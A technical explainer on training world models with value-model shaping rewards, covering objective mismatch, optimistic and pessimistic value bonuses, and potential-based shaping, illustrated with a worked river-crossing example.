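# Using a learned value model as a shaping reward for training world models

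## World models, value models and shaping rewards

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or observation from the current one and an action. A value model is a learned estimate of how good a situation is for some goal. Reinforcement learning has long used the two together, with the value model rating what the world model predicts. A smaller body of work uses the value model's estimates to train the world model itself, either as an extra reward or as a weight on prediction errors. Whether this helps depends a good deal on how the estimates are used and how accurate they are.

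*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which had a separate module for predicting future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with neural networks and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that its own model generated. Today the term often covers video generators too, but *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a video generator only if the predicted future changes with what the robot does. This narrower definition is the useful one here, because rating predicted futures cannot help choose between actions if every action leads to the same prediction.

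### States, actions and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$. The environment then gives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A world model, $p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$, approximates the transition probabilities using adjustable parameters $\theta$.

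The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The return from now on equals the present reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so the value function obeys a one-step equation, the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\ s' \sim p}\left[\, r + \gamma V^\pi(s') \,\right]$$

A value model $V_\phi$ is a trained approximation of this function, and its training targets come from the Bellman equation. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training adjusts $\phi$ to shrink the squared difference between $V_\phi(s)$ and the target $r + \gamma V_\phi(s')$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent moves, without reward, from a state the model values at 0.6 to one it values at 1. The target is 0.9, so the update raises the estimate of 0.6 towards 0.9. Because the target includes the model's own estimate of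 the next state, an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it.

A value model is accurate only where it has had data, and only for a particular policy. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a learned model of the environment can evaluate any policy, whereas a value function is specific to the policy that produced the data. When the policy improves, the old values go out of date, even though the environment's dynamics have not changed.

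Suppose a robot has to cross a river. It can take a bridge, which holds with probability 0.4 (value 1) and collapses with probability 0.6 (value 0), or a detour with a certain value of 0.5. The bridge's expected value is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$, so the detour is better. The world model only has to estimate the probability $q$ that the bridge holds. A planner that uses the model will send the robot over the bridge whenever $q$ is above 0.5.

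### Two ways to train a world model

The usual method is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters that make the recorded transitions as probable as possible.

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, \log p_\theta(s' \mid s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded transitions. When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, Luo and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood estimate is the fraction of times that $s'$ followed $s$ and $a$. If the bridge held on 40 of 100 recorded crossings, maximum likelihood gives $q = 0.4$. When there are too many states to count, a neural network trained by gradient steps replaces the table. For a network that outputs a Gaussian distribution of fixed width, the objective reduces to the mean squared error between the predicted and actual next states. For a language model that writes out the next state as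 text, the objective is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes).

The other method treats prediction as a task for reinforcement learning. The world model samples several predictions for the same state and action, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the above-average ones more likely. The most common recipe is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. From a group of $G$ samples with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, each sample gets an advantage:

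$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of every token in a sample with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in a sample with a negative one. Clipping and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keep the update small. With clipping, once a token's probability has moved in the rewarded direction by more than a set fraction of its value at sampling time, moving it further does not improve the objective. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution has drifted from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

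*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to world models already trained with a likelihood objective. The reward measures how well each sampled prediction matches the next state that actually occurred, using a metric suited to the task, such as exact accuracy for text games or perceptual distance for video frames. In the bridge example, if the bridge collapsed in the recorded crossing and the model sampled four predictions of "holds" and six of "collapses", a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise would have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each "collapses" would then get an advantage of about +0.82 and each "holds" about −1.22.

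The two methods favor different predictions when the outcome is uncertain. Over many recorded crossings, a world model that samples "holds" four times in ten earns an average accuracy reward of $0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.52$, while one that always predicts "collapses" earns 0.6. An accuracy reward therefore pushes $q$ towards 0, and only the KL penalty counteracts this, whereas likelihood is highest at $q = 0.4$. Here the robot would take the detour either way, but if the detour were worth only 0.3, a model with $q = 0$ would lead it to take the detour even though crossing is better. The difference between the methods disappears when the action fully determines the next state.

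GRPO has no value model of its own. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value model alongside the generator and subtracts its estimate from the reward to make the updates less noisy. That value model estimates how much reward the generator's own output will earn, not how good the predicted state is for the robot. *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with the group average, largely because the value model is typically about as big as the generator and needs comparable memory and computation. However, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that a group average cannot assign credit to particular steps within an episode. The normalisation also introduces biases. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) finds that dividing by the length of the output favours shorter correct answers, and that normalising within each question gives some questions more weight than others. For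 a world model, a "question" is a state and an action, so some transitions will count for more than others for reasons unrelated to their importance.

### Objective mismatch

If a world model were perfect, there would be no reason to bring value into its training. A standard theorem, the simulation lemma, supports training for accuracy alone, because it bounds the error in any policy's value by a multiple of the model's worst prediction error. But that multiple can be large. In the form given by Luo and colleagues, it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a world model whose predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in total for any state and action. The lemma then guarantees only that values are off by no more than 49.5, on a scale from 0 to 100. Errors are usually smaller in practice than this worst case, but the bound leaves a lot of room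 for models that predict accurately and still lead to poor plans.

The table compares three world models in the bridge example by their expected log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) and by the value the robot actually gets when it plans with them.

| Predicted probability that the bridge holds | Expected log-likelihood | Robot's choice | Value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.67 | detour | 0.5 |
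| 0.51 | −0.70 | bridge | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | −0.98 | detour | 0.5 |

Of the last two models, the one with $q = 0.51$ predicts much more accurately, but it is the only one of the three that makes the robot choose the wrong action.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They attribute it to the standard procedure, which solves two separate optimisation problems in turn. Training picks the model parameters that maximise the likelihood of recorded transitions, without using the reward. Control then picks the actions that maximise expected reward under the resulting model.

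They tested how much this matters on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole) and making a two-legged figure run (half-cheetah). They trained 1,000 world models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, and plotted each model's likelihood against the reward it earned under the same planner. On data from expert behaviour, models with higher likelihood tended to earn higher reward. On data spread across the whole state space, they saw no clear trend. They also followed cartpole models through training and found that control performance peaked at a very different point from where prediction error on held-out data was lowest.

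Lambert and colleagues started from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, near the maximum of about 180, and searched for changes to its last layer, which held only about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that a model that predicts well but controls badly can lie close to one that controls well. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. The scatter of unaltered models is a better guide to that, and it depended heavily on the data. Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy, which gave transitions near the optimal trajectory more weight in training. It helped on cartpole when data were scarce, but it requires knowing beforehand the optimal trajectory that the model is meant to help find.

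Recent tests on latent world models, which predict a compressed code of the next image rather than the image itself, suggest that the mismatch between prediction accuracy and planning performance is not limited to the small tasks of 2020. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training one such model on a task of pushing a block to a goal. The first extra epoch cut the one-step prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. After that, the error kept falling in all three training runs but planning success stayed flat, and the correlation between the two across fifteen later checkpoints was −0.010. There was room to improve, since success had begun at 80% for starting positions that were rare in the training data. The first epoch did seem to help, so the results suggest that greater accuracy improves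 planning only up to a point, though the evaluation cannot detect differences smaller than about four to seven percentage points.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) offers an explanation. The training loss is an average over recorded data, but a planner uses the model on states that its candidate actions would reach, which often lie outside that data. The largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans under consideration limits the quality of the plan, and the training loss can fall without reducing that gap.

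However, not every failure of this kind comes from the world model. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three checkpoints on a task of moving a point between two rooms. For distant goals, the two most accurate checkpoints left the point farther from its goal than random actions did. Each result comes from a single training seed. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), concluded that the model could reach those distant goals without any changes and that the problem was the planner's objective. If that is right, retraining the world model with a value signal would have been the wrong fix.

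Developers often judge video world models by how good the frames look. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this reliance on visual quality scores a new instance of objective mismatch. In closed-loop tests, where an agent acts on the predictions, *World-in-World* (2025) found that success depended more on how faithfully the predicted motion followed the intended action than on visual quality.

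### Where a value model can enter the training

Training a model to give the right values is only one way to address objective mismatch. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts 46 papers into four families. One corrects for differences between the training data and the data the current policy would produce. Another derives the model and policy objectives from a single probabilistic inference problem. A third makes the planner differentiable so that the task reward can train the model through it. In the largest family, the model must give the right values but need not get every detail of the next state right.

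There are three ways to use a value model in training a world model. Two of them use it as a shaping reward, an extra reward added to the task-defining reward during training to speed up or steer learning.

- A value bonus pays the world model for predicting states that the value model rates highly, which on the bridge means paying it to predict "holds" and so biases $q$ upwards.
- A potential function assigns a number to each state, here the value model's estimate for each stage of a half-built prediction, and the discounted change in that number from one stage to the next is the shaping reward.
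- A value-aware loss counts a prediction error by how much it changes the estimated value, so that a mistake about whether the bridge holds costs more than a mistake about the colour of its planks.

All three change $\theta$, the parameters of the world model. In much of the current literature on robots, the world model instead acts as a simulator that supplies experience and rewards to a policy, and only the policy's parameters change. In the bridge example, the robot would practise on imagined crossings and collect a reward of 1 each time the imagined bridge held. If $q$ were too high, the robot would learn to cross, but its practice would not change $q$, whereas training with a value bonus does. Hou and colleagues also describe systems in which the policy and world model improve together. Both sets of parameters change in these systems, so one has to check which model each reward is training.

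A value model can also be left out of the world model's training and used only afterward, to choose actions. Wu and colleagues built a web agent in which a policy model proposed several actions, a world model predicted the web page that would result from each, and a value model scored the predictions against the goal. The agent then took the action with the highest score. The world model's only training reward was for matching the real page changes. The agent completed 14.29% of its tasks with the GRPO-trained world model, compared with 12.06% with the same model before GRPO.

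## Rewarding a world model for predicting good outcomes

The most direct way to bring a value model into the training of a world model is to add its rating of the predicted outcome to the likelihood. On the bridge, the value model rates "holds" at 1 and "collapses" at 0, so the average rating of the world model's predictions is simply $q$, the predicted probability that the bridge holds. With a bonus of weight $\lambda$, training maximises

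$$0.4\ln q + 0.6\ln(1-q) + \lambda q$$

The first two terms are the expected log-likelihood, which peaks at $q = 0.4$. For a positive $\lambda$ the last term keeps rising all the way to $q = 1$. Training settles where a further gain in bonus would cost an equal amount of likelihood, and setting the derivative to zero finds that point:

$$\frac{0.4}{q} - \frac{0.6}{1-q} + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q - 0.4 = \lambda\, q(1-q)$$

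So any bonus moves the prediction away from 0.4. The table gives the solution for four weights and what the robot does with each model.

| Bonus weight $\lambda$ | Predicted probability $q$ | Robot's choice | Value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.225 | detour | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.400 | detour | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | bridge | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.632 | bridge | 0.4 |

The switch happens at $\lambda = 0.4$, where $q$ reaches 0.5. The negative weight is harmless here, but it would cause the same mistake as the accuracy reward if the detour were worth only 0.3.

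At $\lambda = 1$ the solution is the square root of the true probability, so a bridge that holds one time in a hundred would get a prediction of one in ten. This tenfold exaggeration is proportionally much larger than the one in the table.

More data shrinks the bias. Ten times as many recorded crossings, with their log-likelihoods added up, multiply the likelihood term by ten and leave the bonus as it was. At $\lambda = 1$, $q$ then falls from 0.632 to about 0.424. In general, if the likelihood term has weight $n$ and the recorded frequency is $\hat p$, the shift is

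$$q - \hat p = \frac{\lambda}{n}\,\big(V_{\text{holds}} - V_{\text{collapses}}\big)\, q(1-q)$$

This depends on summing the log-likelihoods. Deep-learning code usually averages them instead, which keeps $n$ at 1 no matter how many crossings the robot records. The bias then remains unless the developer lowers $\lambda$ as data come in.

The same is true if the bonus is applied through reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty that keeps the world model close to a reference model. When the penalty and the bonus have equal weight, the best $q$ for a reference of 0.4 is about 0.644. Further crossings make the reference more accurate but don't weaken the bonus.

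### Optimism for exploration

Some researchers want this bias. The oldest reason comes from adaptive control, where a controller has to learn a system's behaviour while running it. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem that P. R. Kumar and A. Becker solved in 1982.

Suppose a sounder bridge holds with probability 0.7, but a robot has seen it hold only once in three crossings, which happens about 19% of the time. Maximum likelihood gives $q = 1/3$ and the detour is still worth 0.5, so the robot never crosses again and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. A robot that overestimates a bridge keeps crossing it, sees it collapse, and corrects the error. Over time, the errors that remain are therefore pessimistic. Kumar and Becker showed that the model a greedy learner settles on can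 predict at most as much reward as the real system offers.

Their remedy was to bias the estimate the other way. In the additive form that Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give, the rule at time $t$ is

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{i<t} \log p_\theta(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i) + \alpha(t)\, J^*(\theta)$$

Here $J^*(\theta)$ is the highest long-run average reward any policy could earn if the model $\theta$ were true. The weight $\alpha(t)$ has to grow without limit, but more slowly than $t$.

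The bridge example shows why both conditions matter. Here $J^*$ is the larger of $q$ and 0.5, since the robot can always take the detour. After one success in three crossings, the optimistic model scores higher once $\alpha$ passes about 4.1. If $\alpha(t)$ is the natural logarithm of $t$, this happens around the 63rd trip, and the robot tries the bridge again. If the weight stopped growing at 4, the robot would always take the detour. If the robot keeps crossing, the likelihood term grows in proportion to $t$ and outweighs the more slowly growing bonus.

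The guarantee follows from the same two conditions. Because the weight grows without limit, the model that the learner settles on predicts a reward at least as high as the best one available. Because the weight grows slowly, that model also correctly predicts the results of the actions the learner takes, so the policy's actual reward matches the prediction and the policy must be optimal. The model may still be wrong about actions the learner has stopped taking, so the guarantee covers the policy's behaviour but only some of the model's predictions.

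Kumar and Becker's result holds only in the long run. Mete and colleagues proved that regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Their proof uses a weight that depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, which a learner would not normally know. In simulations they used $10 \log t$ instead, and their method had lower regret on all three test problems than two standard exploration algorithms, UCRL2 and a form of Thompson sampling.

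All of this assumes a table of states. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, extended the idea to general classes of models, including neural networks. Their method (MEX) chooses the world model and the policy together:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\pi}\ V^{\pi}_{\theta} + \eta \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

$V^\pi_\theta$ is the value that the policy $\pi$ would have if the model $\theta$ were true, and $\eta$ stays fixed throughout. Over $K$ episodes the regret grows roughly with $\sqrt K$, so a hundred times as many episodes lead to only about ten times as much regret. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true model and that accuracy on past data carries over well enough to new situations.

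For neural networks, Liu and colleagues train the world model by gradient steps, which requires knowing how a change in $\theta$ changes the value:

$$\nabla_\theta V^\pi_\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s', r \mid s,a)\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The bracket is an advantage for outcomes, which is positive when the predicted outcome is better than the average for that action. In the bridge example with $q = 0.4$, "holds" scores +0.6 and "collapses" scores −0.4, so the update makes "holds" more likely. $V$ and $Q$ come from a value model trained on data that the world model generates, so a learned value model is training the world model here.

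The experiments compared MEX with model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which is the same algorithm without the value gradient. The tests used simulated walking and running robots, some of which earned a reward only on reaching a target speed. MEX did better by a steady margin across five random seeds, and one would expect optimism to matter most on the sparse-reward tasks. But the practical version averages the log-likelihood and gives the value term a constant weight, so the theorem does not directly cover it. Its world model can stay optimistic even after a lot of data.

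*Optimistic World Models* (2026) builds deep world models on Kumar and Becker's rule. It states the rule for an average log-likelihood, so the weight must fall to zero, but more slowly than $1/t$. This is the earlier condition divided by $t$, and meeting it would remove the lasting bias.

### Pessimism for learning from fixed data

Optimism works because the robot tests its optimistic estimates by acting on them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism then backfires because it raises the estimated value of actions the data barely cover, the policy confidently picks those actions, and the mistake is discovered only when the policy is deployed.

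Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, therefore reversed the sign of the bonus. Their world model minimises

$$\lambda V^\pi_\theta - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log p_\theta(s', r \mid s,a)\right]$$

A positive $\lambda$ here corresponds to a negative $\lambda$ on the bridge. Training alternates between improving the policy inside the world model and adjusting the world model so that the policy does worse. The adjustment follows the MEX gradient in the opposite direction, and it takes $V$ and $Q$ from the same value model that trains the policy.

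The likelihood term covers only recorded transitions, whereas the adversarial value term covers whatever the policy does in imagination. With a small $\lambda$, the likelihood term dominates where there are data and the value term dominates elsewhere. For example, if the log contains no crossings of a certain bridge, the likelihood term does not penalize the model for predicting that the bridge will collapse.

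The theory behind RAMBO comes from earlier work by Uehara and Sun. They consider every model whose average distance from the maximum-likelihood model, measured on the recorded data, is within a set limit, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. With high probability, this worst-case value is no higher than the policy's true value. The resulting policy is also about as good as any policy whose behaviour the data cover. RAMBO approximates this method by replacing the distance limit with a fixed $\lambda$ and the ordinary likelihood loss, and by searching for the worst case with gradient steps, which may not reach it.

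Rigter and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks where an expert scores roughly 100. The table shows total scores for twelve walking and running datasets and for six in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze.

| Method | Walking and running (12 datasets) | Maze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO, best of three settings | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen without trial runs | 785.5 | 37.8 |
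| RAMBO with no adversarial updates | 694.4 | 45.8 |
| Best competing method | 773.0 (MOReL) | 378.0 (IQL) |

On the walking and running tasks, pessimism seems to add roughly 90 to 130 points out of about 1,200. The upper figure is probably too high, because it comes from picking the best of three settings for each dataset after seeing the results. One of those settings was $\lambda = 0$, which did best on some datasets. RAMBO also did worse than most of its competitors on datasets that included expert behaviour. In the mazes, it scored far below IQL, which uses no world model.

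Later work has tried to make the method more stable. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the policy as a leader and the world model as a follower that adapts to it. This approach outperformed a range of earlier methods on twelve noisy D4RL tasks and three tasks of controlling a fusion reactor's plasma. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) reports that adversarial training can make the value estimates diverge at some settings of $\lambda$. This is a serious practical problem because there is no safe way to find out which settings work when the data are fixed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the deliberate pessimism, so researchers disagree about whether fixed data call for it.

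### The case for keeping preference out of prediction

A simple argument against all of these methods is that a world model should predict what will happen and other components should evaluate whether that is good. The argument has three premises.

1. A planner treats the world model's probabilities as estimates of what will happen. It multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and picks the action with the highest total.
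2. A value bonus shifts those probabilities towards outcomes that the value model rates highly, for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence about the environment.
3. The shift is largest where data are scarce.

If all three conditions hold, the planner counts value twice, once in the predicted probability and again when it multiplies that probability by the value. This double counting is greatest where the planner has the least evidence. At $\lambda = 1$, the planner estimates the bridge's value at 0.632, but the actual value is 0.4.

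Suppose, as an extreme case of the third premise, that there is also a ferry nobody has ever taken. The likelihood term then doesn't depend on the ferry's predicted chance of a safe crossing, so any positive bonus drives that prediction to 1. The robot would prefer the ferry to a detour worth 0.99. The average prediction error on a large dataset without ferry trips would look excellent and wouldn't reveal the problem.

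A biased model is also harder to reuse. Imagine that a maintenance crew uses the robot's world model to decide whether the bridge needs repair. The crew wants to know how often it collapses. A model trained with $\lambda = 1$ would report a collapse rate of about 37% when the real rate is 60%, because of a preference that belonged to the robot. The bonus was never about the crew's problem, and the crew could not remove it without knowing $\lambda$, the value model and the amount of data behind each prediction. (Some shaping rewards avoid the problem because they cancel out over a whole prediction, but a plain value bonus does not.)

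Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who describes the brain as a kind of model-based reinforcement learner, draws a related distinction. In an online exchange, he argued that the true value function is not part of the world model. In his account, the cortex contains the world model and the striatum contains the value function. A person's world model may come to include a representation of their value function, just as it includes one of their arm, but the actual value function drives their decisions, just as the actual arm is what moves.

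Byrnes's main argument is that some component has to feed directly into decisions, and if that component is a variable inside the world model, something must label it as the value function. He asked how the right variable would get that label, and what would happen if the world model had no variable resembling a value function.

The other participant treated values as a hidden variable in a learned model of the reward signal, where they help explain the signal. This has the advantage of letting the agent represent the possibility that heroin triggers the reward signal without being valuable. In reply to Byrnes's challenge, he said that the part of the world model dealing with values probably has a good deal of built-in structure, though he admitted that many questions about it remain open. He also conceded that people sometimes do things they know at the time to be against their values, so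 whatever drives their moment-to-moment choices cannot be their values, or even their estimate of them.

This disagreement matters less for the value bonus than it might appear. Even in the opposing view, values attach to things in an underlying model of the facts, and nobody in the exchange proposed rewarding that model for predicting pleasant facts. In another discussion with Byrnes, a commenter thought it more natural for a neural network to output the value alongside its predictions. Training could still score that network's predictions on likelihood alone, because where the value is computed doesn't determine how the predictions are trained.

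Keeping the world model and the value function in separate modules may also protect less than it seems to. A different commenter suggested that a simple value function could learn to copy the world model's forecasts of whether a plan will meet the agent's goals, so an optimistic forecast would also raise the value estimate. None of these exchanges is based on experiments with a value bonus, and the derivation above is better evidence against the bonus than they are.

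### Can a controlled bias be worth having?

Kumar and Becker, Liu and colleagues, and Rigter and colleagues all deliberately bias the world model, and some of their methods come with proofs. The argument for separation would be too broad if it ruled out these methods.

I think it mostly doesn't apply to them, because each one breaks a premise.

Kumar and Becker's bonus shrinks relative to the data wherever the learner keeps acting, so the second premise holds only for a time. With MEX, the learner soon tests whatever the model overestimates. RAMBO uses its world model as an adversary to train the policy against, not as a forecast, and only the policy is deployed, so the first premise fails.

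It also helps to know how large the bias can be. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds an imaginary "heaven" state to the model. The agent can jump there from real states, which raises the return of every policy. The overestimate is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the expected amount of jumping to heaven, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an expected amount of 0.001 allows an overestimate of at most 0.1. An ordinary value bonus in a neural network has no such limit.

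Even a helpful bias can be kept out of the world model. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a penalty from the value estimate in proportion to the estimate's uncertainty. Optimistic algorithms can add a bonus to the value estimate instead. In the bridge example, $q$ would stay at 0.4 and the penalty would be a separate number, which the maintenance crew could ignore.

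The penalty requires an estimate of uncertainty, which Rigter and colleagues point out can be unreliable for neural networks. RAMBO's main claimed advantage is that it avoids such estimates. Yet MOReL, its closest competitor on walking and running, uses this kind of penalty and came within about four points per dataset of RAMBO's best result. On that evidence, biasing the world model is a workable way to be cautious, with at most a modest advantage over biasing the values.

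### Does a small model need to know what matters?

The other objection is that a world model with too few parameters cannot get everything right, and likelihood does not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that this can reverse a decision. In its example, each action leads to one outcome that determines the reward and $d$ others that are irrelevant. The model has to use a single probability for all $1 + d$ outcomes, and maximum likelihood sets it to the average over them.

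In the bridge example, suppose the model must use a single probability for the bridge holding and for each of its nine lamps being lit. The bridge holds 40% of the time, and each lamp is lit 90% of the time. The maximum-likelihood fit is $(0.4 + 9 \times 0.9)/10 = 0.85$, so the robot crosses. Fitting the same model only to whether the bridge holds, which is the outcome that affects reward, gives 0.4, so the robot takes the detour. Real networks are rarely so constrained, but the example shows that a likelihood objective can use a model's capacity on details that don't affect reward.

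However, a value bonus would push the shared number above 0.85, further from the correct value of 0.4 for the bridge, because it rewards the model for predicting that the bridge holds, whether or not that is correct. A negative bonus could lower the number, but choosing the weight that brings it to 0.4 would require already knowing the answer. The small model needs a loss that penalizes errors on the bridge more than errors on the lamps, as a value-aware loss does.

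## When a shaping reward leaves the best prediction unchanged

A value bonus changes which prediction scores best. Another kind of shaping reward avoids this by giving bonuses for changes in a rating instead of for the rating itself, so the bonuses cancel by the end.

The idea comes from work on policies. A designer who wants a robot to find a distant goal might reward it for every step that brings it closer. The robot can then step back and forth, collecting the reward each time it moves closer. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells in a small grid world earns a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with such a bonus, none of the agents learned the task.

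### The theorem and its proof

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed charging the agent for going back. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and pays the agent for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) summarises an earlier proof that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with a potential-based shaping reward is also optimal without it. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate.

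The proof adds up the payments over an episode that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Each state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters it and once with a minus sign when the agent leaves, and the discounts match. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is fixed before the agent acts, so it doesn't affect which action is best. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero over an endless episode. Every policy's expected return then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

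Khabibullaev and Dandekar explain that the formula is also necessary to guarantee an unchanged optimal policy without extra information about the environment's transitions and rewards. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), any shaping reward of another form changes the optimal policy in some environment. In a particular environment, though, such a reward may leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a bonus of 0.05 for crossing the bridge would raise its value from 0.40 to 0.45, still below the detour's 0.5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in each task, but a designer has to know the task to use the ones that don't fit the formula.

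### The potential at the end of an episode

When an episode does end, the term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ remains and depends on the state where the agent ended up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares $1000\gamma$ with $100 + 10\gamma$, so it prefers the goal with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above $10/99$, or about 0.1.

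Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. This doesn't work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the total. His solution is to set the potential to zero at the state where the episode stops and still give the last shaping reward. This takes back everything the agent has gained from shaping on the way. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

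The same rule applies when a step limit cuts the episode short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at their limit of 324 steps, by which point the discount of 0.99 had reduced it to about 4% of its size. Without discounting, it would have kept its full size.

### From policies to predictions

The theorem is about policies, but we can derive a version for world models just by redefining the state and the action. For a world model that builds its prediction piece by piece, the state is the real context $c$ (the environment's current state and the robot's action) together with the prediction so far, $y_{1:k}$. The action is the next token, or the next latent variable in a model that refines an image in stages. The final reward is the accuracy of the finished prediction.

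The discount here applies to the steps of writing the prediction and has nothing to do with the robot's own rewards. It is usually 1. The shaping payments for a prediction with $N$ pieces then add up to

$$\Phi(c, y_{1:N}) - \Phi(c)$$

The second term is the same for every prediction from the same context. So shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best prediction under any accuracy reward only if every finished prediction has the same potential. Zero is the safest choice because, with a discount below 1, any other shared value would shrink more for long predictions than for short ones and so favour one length.

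Suppose the world model can write two predictions about the bridge: "the deck sags and the bridge collapses" or "the deck stays level and the bridge holds". A prediction earns 1 if it matches the real outcome, so the first earns 0.6 on average and the second earns 0.4. The value model assigns 0.4 to the context alone, 0.1 to the context followed by "the deck sags", and 0.9 to the context followed by "the deck stays level". Both finished predictions have a potential of zero.

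| Prediction | Shaping for first half | Shaping for second half | Average match reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sags, collapses | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Stays level, holds | +0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The shaping rewards add up to −0.4 in both rows, so "collapses" stays ahead by 0.2. If the developer forgets to cancel a final potential of 0.3 on "holds", its total rises to 0.3 and it overtakes "collapses". Any uncancelled difference above 0.2 in favor of "holds" would also put it ahead. If the developer keeps the value model's full ratings for the finished predictions, 1 for "holds" and 0 for "collapses", "holds" gains 1 point relative to "collapses", the same as under the value bonus with a weight of 1.

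Leaving out the last shaping reward also reverses the ranking of the two predictions here. "Holds" would keep the +0.5 from its first half and total 0.9, while "collapses" would total 0.3.

In a similar case, *PhysEDA* (2026) builds a circuit layout step by step from an empty one and notes that the shaping correction depends only on the final layout. By Grześ's argument, shaping is guaranteed to leave the best layout unchanged only if that correction is the same for every final layout.

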